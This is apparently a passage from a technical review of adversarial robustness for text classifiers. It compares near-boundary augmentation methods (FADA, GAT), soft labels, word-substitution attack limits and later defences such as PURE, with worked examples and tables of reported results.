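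2. Freeze the encoder and train a decoder, which turns z back into the original sentence.
3. Encode a training sentence and move its z in small steps towards the point where the classifier gives every class the same probability.
4. Decode the shifted z into a new sentence.
5. Run the new sentence through the encoder and classifier, and use the resulting probabilities as its soft label.

The third step is

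$$z^{(n)}=z^{(n-1)}-\lambda\,\nabla_{z}\,L\big(C(z^{(n-1)}),\bar{y}\big)$$

where C is the classifier, λ is the step size and ȳ is the target of equal probabilities. Suppose there are two classes and z is a single number, equal to the gap between their scores. With λ = 1, a z of 2 moves to 1.62, 1.28 and 1.00 in three steps, and the probability of the favoured class falls from 88% to 73%. The steps shrink as z nears the boundary, so small ones approach it without crossing.

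Decoding can still move the text away from the point that z had reached, which is why the method scores the finished sentence again. The decoder also has to avoid simply reproducing the original. It normally picks at random from the k most probable next words. When several words are about equally likely, it skips the most probable few to add variety. When a few words are much more likely than the rest, it keeps them, since they are probably essential to the meaning. (The published pseudocode has these two conditions the wrong way round.)

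Jin, Lee and colleagues tested the method with little training data. The table gives BERT's average accuracy over five runs. SUBJ is a set of sentences that a classifier must label as subjective or objective. In GPT3-MIX, an earlier method, the language model GPT-3 writes new texts with soft labels but does not aim for the classifier's boundary.

| Dataset and share of training data | No added texts | GPT3-MIX | Near-boundary texts |
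|---|---|---|---|
| SUBJ, 1% | 73.4% | 90.6% | 86.7% |
| SUBJ, 10% | 77.7% | 91.1% | 91.7% |
| IMDb, 1% | 70.0% | 86.2% | 84.6% |
| IMDb, 10% | 81.6% | – | 87.7% |

Near-boundary texts helped in every case, but with 1% of the data GPT-3's texts helped more. The order was different under attack:

| Added texts | SUBJ, TextFooler | SUBJ, PWWS | IMDb, TextFooler | IMDb, PWWS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random word edits | 22% | 30% | 0% | 0% |
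| GPT3-MIX | 8% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| Near-boundary texts | 36% | 42% | 6% | 4% |

Jin, Lee and colleagues describe this as consistent with Zhu and colleagues' finding that near-boundary data improve robustness, but the evidence is thin. Every robust accuracy is an even whole percentage, as it would be if each dataset's test used only 50 texts, and the reported attack success rates also fit that size. If the tests were that small, the IMDb result under TextFooler is three texts classified correctly under attack against one, and the SUBJ result is 18 against 11 for random edits. The comparison also lacks a model trained without added texts.

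To test the effect of soft labels, the researchers gave the same kind of generated texts the hard labels of their original sentences. Clean accuracy fell from 88.9% to 87.2% on SST-2 and from 86.7% to 86.4% on SUBJ. Both drops are small, and the one on SUBJ is well within the hard-label results' standard deviation of 5.0 points. Accuracy fell much further, from 68.2% to 51.3%, on a task that involves classifying questions into six types. The researchers did not report how hard labels affected robustness.

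### What each label asks of the boundary

With a soft label q, the cross-entropy loss for two classes becomes

$$L=-q\ln p-(1-q)\ln(1-p)$$

where p is the model's probability for "positive". This loss is lowest when p equals q. The table applies it to the friendly version of the invented review, to which the source model gave a probability of 0.58.

| Label | Probability with the lowest loss | What training does to the boundary |
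|---|---|---|
| 100% positive | As close to 100% as possible | Keeps pushing it away from the text |
| 75% positive | 75% | Pushes it away until the score gap is 1.10 |
| 58% positive | 58% | Reproduces the source model's prediction |
| 50% positive | 50% | Draws it through the text |

FADA's hard label is the better choice if readers clearly see the review as positive, because the source model's confidence is then too low and the new model's should be higher. If readers are evenly split, training on the hard label moves the boundary away from a text that belongs on it.

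Jin, Lee and colleagues take their soft labels from the classifier, so the labels reflect the classifier's uncertainty rather than a reader's. One of their generated reviews ends with "you are in for hatred!" where the original has a treat, yet its soft label is still 75% positive. Soft labels can also preserve a classifier's mistakes. The source model gave the fully attacked version of the invented review a 0.41 probability of being positive, although a reader would still call it positive. Training a new model with a soft label of 41% would teach it the same error, which the original label would correct.

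Basing labels on readers' votes would avoid both problems. If nine out of ten people call a text positive, its label could be 90% positive, whatever the source model predicts. Kaushik and colleagues paid 15 cents for each label check in a sentence-pair task. At that price, three checks for each of SST-2's 67,349 training sentences would cost about $30,000. Ten checks for each of 1,000 friendly texts would cost $1,500 and would be enough to estimate how often the original label is wrong and how often readers are divided.

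## What the robustness measurements establish

A robust accuracy measures only how well a classifier did against one attack under one set of limits, even if every friendly text has the right label. Zhu and colleagues tested GAT against five attacks and FADA alone against one. The classifiers may have become harder to fool in general, or only with changes like those in their training texts.

### Limits on the attacks

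Zhu and colleagues let the attacks change at most 15% of the words in a text on SST-2 and 10% on IMDb, and choose from at most 50 synonyms for each word. Each altered text also had to score at least 0.84 for similarity in meaning to the original. They took these limits from earlier work and applied them to TextFooler, TextBugger and BAE.

An attack can fail under these limits when it would succeed under looser ones. The invented review "A touching story with brilliant acting and a satisfying ending" has ten words, and the attack crossed the boundary on the third substitution. Fifteen percent of ten words is 1.5, so the limit allows one change, or two if the program rounds up. The attack would fail, and the review would count as robust even though the classifier has no defence.

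The limit on changed words probably matters most for TextFooler on SST-2, because without it the attack changes slightly more than 15% of the words on average.

Tight limits on an attack make it less likely to change the label a reader would give, but they also mean that the score covers only small changes to the text. GAT's best result under TextFooler on SST-2, 52.5%, is the share of sentences that withstood one search limited to about two substitutions. Allowing a third substitution, or searching better for two, might fool the classifier on more sentences.

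All five attacks also use the classifier's scores to choose their changes, so an overconfident classifier can give what Wang and Lin describe as an illusion of robustness. If its top probability stays near 100% whichever word an attack deletes, the attack has little to guide its choice of substitutions, even when one would change the prediction.

An attack that uses the classifier's gradients is a useful check. In *Fast Adversarial Training against Textual Adversarial Attacks*, Yang, Liu and He (2024) tested their defence with one such attack, GBDA. On IMDb, their model scored 70.8% under TextFooler but 46.8% under GBDA. Zhu and colleagues did not test GAT against a gradient-based attack.

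### Why scores from different papers cannot be ranked

Papers that use the same model, dataset and attack can still report very different scores. *Adversarial Defence without Adversarial Defence* (Wang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025), for example, tests several of the same defences as Zhu and colleagues. The table shows the robust accuracy that four papers report for BERT on SST-2 under TextFooler.

| Paper | Test sentences | Limit on changed words | No defence | FreeLB | TA-VAT |
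|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 872 | 15% | 32.8% | 42.7% | 40.4% |
| Zhu, Liu and colleagues | 872 | Not stated | 8.1% | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Wang and Lin | 1,821 | Software default | 6.6% | 8.6% | 10.7% |
| Wang, Xiao and colleagues | 1,821 | Software default | 6.3% | 10.8% | 12.2% |

Without a defence, BERT's clean accuracy was between 91.5% and 92.4% in all four papers, but its robust accuracy differed by 24.7 points between the first two rows. That difference is larger than the 19.7 points that the best version of GAT added. The most likely reason is that Zhu, Liu and colleagues used a less restricted attack, since their figures are close to those from the software's default settings.

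The size of an improvement also depends on the attack. FreeLB added 9.9 points in the first row but only 1.8 to 4.4 in the others, and GAT's gains might also shrink under a less restricted attack. FreeLB did better than TA-VAT in the first row and worse in the rest, though most of these gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

The training data can differ as well. Wang and Lin used a version of SST-2 with 6,920 training sentences, about a tenth as many as Zhu and colleagues had.

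Figures in the same table may not be comparable either. Yang, Liu and He measured their own method by attacking 800 test texts, but copied the TextFooler results for ordinary BERT and four other defences from an earlier paper.

A fixed set of adversarial texts makes comparison easier. Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that on the SST-2 texts in one such set, AdvGLUE, FreeLB lowered BERT's accuracy from 31.3% to 30.1%, although it had raised accuracy under TextFooler. PGD raised accuracy on both. However, a fixed set is not built by searching for the weak points of the particular model under test.

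### Words shared by training and test attacks

A classifier can also do well because it has already seen the attacker's substitutes. Zhu, Liu and colleagues use this to explain why robust accuracy on SST-2 rose from 16.1% to 52.5% when they added TextFooler's texts to the training set. The same step raised robust accuracy on QNLI from 16.8% to 45.3%.

TextFooler looks up the same neighbours of a word whichever classifier it attacks. If it replaces "brilliant" with "dazzling" in the training texts, a model trained on those texts learns that "dazzling" can appear in positive reviews. A later attack then has one fewer substitute that works.

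Zhu, Liu and colleagues expect this to help even when the test attack differs from the training attack, but they used TextFooler for both in this experiment. The gain may therefore come partly from other features of TextFooler, such as the order in which it changes words.

*MPAT* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence that new words can improve robustness without searching for the boundary. The method paraphrases parts of a text, replaces some words with random synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, and then perturbs the embeddings. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues also trained models with each change alone. The table gives accuracy on attacked IMDb reviews, apparently under the PWWS attack, which also takes its synonyms from WordNet. The LSTM is an older type of recurrent network.

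| Change used in training | LSTM | BERT |
|---|---|---|
| None | 21.6% | 59.4% |
| Paraphrases | 44.5% | 60.4% |
| Random synonyms | 80.3% | 72.1% |
| Embedding perturbations | 23.2% | 70.4% |
| All three | 83.9% | 83.9% |

Synonyms that the program picked at random, without checking their effect on any classifier, gave the LSTM almost all of its gain and helped BERT by nearly 13 points. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues do not make clear whether they generated new attacks on each defended model or reused texts that had fooled the undefended one. Reused texts would make the defences look stronger.

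FADA's entire gain could come from the same source, because a friendly text keeps every substitute word except the last. The results under different attacks fit this explanation, though the differences between attacks are too small to rule out chance. When Zhu and colleagues added friendly texts to FreeLB++ on SST-2, robust accuracy rose by about 7 points under TextFooler and 6 under TextBugger, but only 3 to 4 under BAE, which takes its substitutes from a language model.

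Shared words do not easily explain why friendly texts did better than crossed ones, because a crossed text contains the same substitutes plus one more. But the advantage was small enough that it could be due to chance.

### A test with separate word lists

Researchers could separate the effect of the words from the effect of the boundary as follows:

1. Divide all the possible substitute words at random into two lists, A and B, with no word in both.
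2. Attack the source model using only list A, and make crossed and friendly texts from the results.
3. Make the random-synonym control texts suggested earlier, again using only list A.
4. Train one model on the clean texts plus each of these sets, and another on the clean texts plus extra copies of them.
5. Attack every model twice under the same limits, once with each list.
6. Repeat the experiment with the lists swapped and with new random divisions.

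Suppose the model trained on extra copies scores 40% under both attacks, while the model trained on friendly texts scores 50% against list A and 43% against list B. Then seven points of the ten-point gain against list A depend on having seen the attacker's words. If the control model scores 42% against list B, only one of the remaining three points comes from choosing texts near the boundary.

A one-point effect would be hard to detect with the 872 test sentences that Zhu and colleagues used. Splitting the synonyms would also weaken both attacks, so the scores would be comparable only within the experiment.

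### Texts near an outdated boundary

Friendly texts lie near the source model's boundary, but the model being trained has its own boundary, which moves with every update. In the earlier linear example, undoing the fourth step left the point at (2.1, −0.2), which is 0.1 short of the boundary when w = (3, 4) and b = −5. The table shows where the same point lies relative to the boundaries of two other classifiers with the same b. All three classify the original point, (3, 1), correctly.

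| Weights | Score of the friendly point | Position relative to the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 0.5 | 0.1 short |
| (4, 3) | 2.8 | 0.56 short |
| (1.4, 4.8) | −3.02 | 0.6 past |

The point is no longer close to the second classifier's boundary and has already crossed the third's. Successful training also tends to make friendly texts less useful, because it moves the boundary away from them.

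Zhu and colleagues acknowledge this risk, but robust accuracy still rose slowly over ten epochs of GAT with FreeLB++30, so the fixed texts did not prevent further improvement. However, GAT computes new embedding perturbations throughout training, and these could account for the rise.

Yang, Liu and He give indirect evidence of how quickly perturbations go out of date. They compared the perturbations of the same IMDb reviews in successive epochs and found that 77% to 97% of the entries kept the same sign, whereas about half would match if the perturbations were unrelated. They then reused each perturbation for two or three epochs. The table shows the resulting accuracy under the TextFooler attack.

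| New perturbations | Relative training time | IMDb | AG News | QNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every epoch | 100% | 70.8% | 62.3% | 48.3% |
| Every two epochs | 75% | 68.8% | 60.4% | 48.4% |
| Every three epochs | 67% | 64.0% | 60.1% | 45.8% |

With 800 test texts, only the 6.8-point fall on IMDb is clearly larger than sampling error. That fall still shows that reusing perturbations for three epochs can reduce robustness, and Zhu and colleagues used the same friendly texts for ten epochs. Word substitutions may stay useful for longer than embedding perturbations, because different classifiers often have trouble with the same words.

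Adding more fixed texts may not solve the problem. Wang, Xiao and colleagues added up to four attacked versions of each SST-2 sentence to the training set. Robustness generally improved as they added more, but levelled off once the training set was four or five times its original size.

Before regenerating friendly texts, researchers could check how quickly the existing ones go out of date. After each epoch, they could run the texts through the current model and record the class probabilities. If most texts were now classified with high confidence, or were on the wrong side of the boundary, there would be a good case for making new ones.

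### Attacks that continue past the boundary

Ordinary attacks stop at the first wrong prediction, so many of the texts they produce lie just past the boundary. In *ADDMU*, Yin, Li and colleagues (2022) also tested far-boundary attacks, which continue until the classifier's probability for the wrong class reaches a high threshold (90% for SST-2 and two other datasets).

In one example, a review says a football team's fans can celebrate because "the Steelers still rock with six rings". Replacing "rock" with "trembles" made the classifier choose the wrong class with 57% confidence. When the attack also replaced "still" with "again", that confidence rose to 95%.

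Perturbing the text further was not much harder. TextFooler's success rate on SST-2 fell from 95.1% to 94.8%. Averaged across three attacks, human ratings of how well the altered texts preserved the original meaning fell from 3.96 to 3.90 out of 5.

Far-boundary attacks matter more for systems that reject uncertain predictions than for measuring robust accuracy. They are not a stricter test of robust accuracy, because every confident mistake also counts as an ordinary one. On SST-2, a simple detector that flags low confidence caught 64.0% of ordinary TextFooler texts but only 31.2% of far-boundary ones. Yin and colleagues developed a detector that measures how much predictions vary when random words are hidden or random parts of the network are switched off. It caught 67.1% of the ordinary texts and 62.0% of the far-boundary ones.

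Far-boundary texts also have a different effect in training. Yin and colleagues added each kind of crossed text to the SST-2 training set and then attacked the resulting models. A lower attack success rate means a more robust model.

| Attack on the new model | Trained with ordinary crossed texts | Trained with far-boundary texts |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary TextFooler | 87.2% | 90.2% |
| Far-boundary TextFooler | 82.3% | 77.1% |

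Each kind of perturbed text helped most against the matching attack. Zhu and colleagues tested friendly texts, which stop short of the decision boundary, only against attacks that stop once the prediction changes. Their results do not show whether friendly texts help prevent confident mistakes.

Distance from the boundary may not be the best guide to which texts are useful for training. Yin and colleagues also selected a quarter of their ordinary crossed texts, choosing those whose predictions changed little when words were hidden but varied when parts of the network were switched off. Training on these 2,799 texts worked at least as well as training on all 11,199. It lowered TextFooler's success rate to 85.1%, slightly below the 87.4% for the full set.

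### Later defences

Several later methods improve robustness without looking for texts just short of the boundary. The table shows results for BERT under the TextFooler attack. The papers use different settings, so each defence is comparable only with the undefended model in its own row.

| Defence | Main idea | Dataset | No defence | With defence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast Adversarial Training | One gradient step on the embeddings | IMDb | 24.5% | 70.8% |
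| MPAT | Paraphrases, synonyms and gradient steps | IMDb | 43.7% | 86.0% |
| SemRoDe | Training on attacked texts | SST-2 | 8.1% | 40.2% |
| ADPMIXUP | Training on attacked texts | SST-2 | 8.1% | 67.9% |
| TTSO++ | Dividing class scores during training | SST-2 | 6.6% | 43.3% |
| PURE | Removing the main direction from word vectors | SST-2 | 6.3% | 30.4% |

Fast Adversarial Training starts each perturbation in roughly the direction it had in the previous epoch, then takes one gradient step. It can train for 30 epochs in the time that five-step PGD takes for ten. Starting in a random direction instead gave 67.3% on IMDb, so most of the gain did not depend on reusing the earlier directions.

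That result may help explain why GAT with FGM, which also takes one step, did unexpectedly well on IMDb. Zhu and colleagues tested FGM without friendly texts only on SST-2, so the single step may account for much of GAT's IMDb score.

Like GAT, MPAT combines word changes with gradient steps, but it chooses synonyms at random and adds a loss that keeps the model's internal vectors for the original and altered texts close together.

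The figures for SemRoDe and ADPMIXUP come from Zhu, Liu and colleagues, who left both methods out of their main comparison because they train on attacked texts, which reveals information about the attack. ADPMIXUP mixes adapters, small modules added to a model, while SemRoDe aims to make the model's internal representations robust to word changes.

TTSO++, Wang and Lin's variant of the temperature scaling described earlier, divides the class scores by a slightly larger number when the model is less certain. With two classes, the divisor stays between 10 and about 10.35, so the method is nearly the same as always dividing by 10. It scored 1.6 points higher than the fixed version, a difference within sampling error.

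PURE, which Wang, Xiao and colleagues introduced, uses no adversarial examples at all. It puts the vectors that BERT computes for a text's tokens into the rows of a matrix X, finds the direction v₁ that accounts for most of their size, and removes it:

$$X\leftarrow X-(Xv_1)v_1^{\top}$$

For example, if the rows are (5, 1) and (5, −1), the main direction is (1, 0), and removing it leaves (0, 1) and (0, −1). Wang, Xiao and colleagues argue that attackers exploit such dominant directions. Removing the main direction lowered clean accuracy on SST-2 from 92.1% to 90.9%.

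None of these later papers compares its method with FADA or GAT, and Wang and Lin's benchmark omits both, so they neither confirm nor contradict the 2022 results. Anyone repeating the 2022 experiments would also have to guess which attack produced the friendly texts.

### Classifiers built from large language models

Most of these experiments used BERT or similar models with fewer than 200 million parameters. Wang and Lin excluded generative language models because Llama 3 and Phi-3 had lower clean accuracy than BERT on some of the benchmark's tasks. But later in 2025, Wang, Xiao and colleagues trained a classifier from Qwen2.5, a newer generative model, and it had higher clean accuracy than BERT on SST-2.

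Higher clean accuracy did not make the Qwen2.5 classifier more robust. It scored 5.7% under TextFooler, about the same as BERT's 6.3%. PURE also helped it much less:

| Directions removed from Qwen2.5 | Clean accuracy | Under TextFooler | Under TextBugger |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.5% | 5.7% | 34.7% |
| 1 | 91.4% | 9.1% | 34.3% |
| 3 | 91.2% | 13.2% | 39.8% |
| 5 | 87.6% | 13.7% | 39.3% |

Removing one direction raised BERT's accuracy under TextFooler attacks by 24 points but Qwen2.5's by only 3.4. Wang, Xiao and colleagues suggest that larger generative models spread information over more directions. A defence that works well on BERT may therefore need changes to work on a large language model.

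Wang and Lin's results give some indication of how adversarial training varies with model size. The table shows accuracy on SST-2 under TextFooler. BGE-M3 is a model that turns texts into vectors.

| Model | Parameters | No defence | PGD | TA-VAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 109 million | 6.6% | 8.7% | 10.7% |
| RoBERTa | 124 million | 7.8% | 8.8% | 9.2% |
| DeBERTa | 184 million | 8.6% | 8.7% | 11.0% |
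| BGE-M3 | 567 million | 6.6% | 6.6% | 6.7% |

Adversarial training did not help the larger models more, and it had almost no effect on the largest. This is weak evidence about the effect of size, because the models also differ in design and pretraining. Wang and Lin also used the same perturbation settings for every model, but Zhu, Liu and colleagues found that RoBERTa and DeBERTa could tolerate larger perturbations than BERT.

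None of these papers tests near-boundary augmentation on a classifier built from a large language model. FADA would be easier to try, since TextFooler needs only class scores to generate the texts and the new model can then train on them as usual. GAT would also have to compute gradients for every perturbation, which would take far more computation for a model with billions of parameters.
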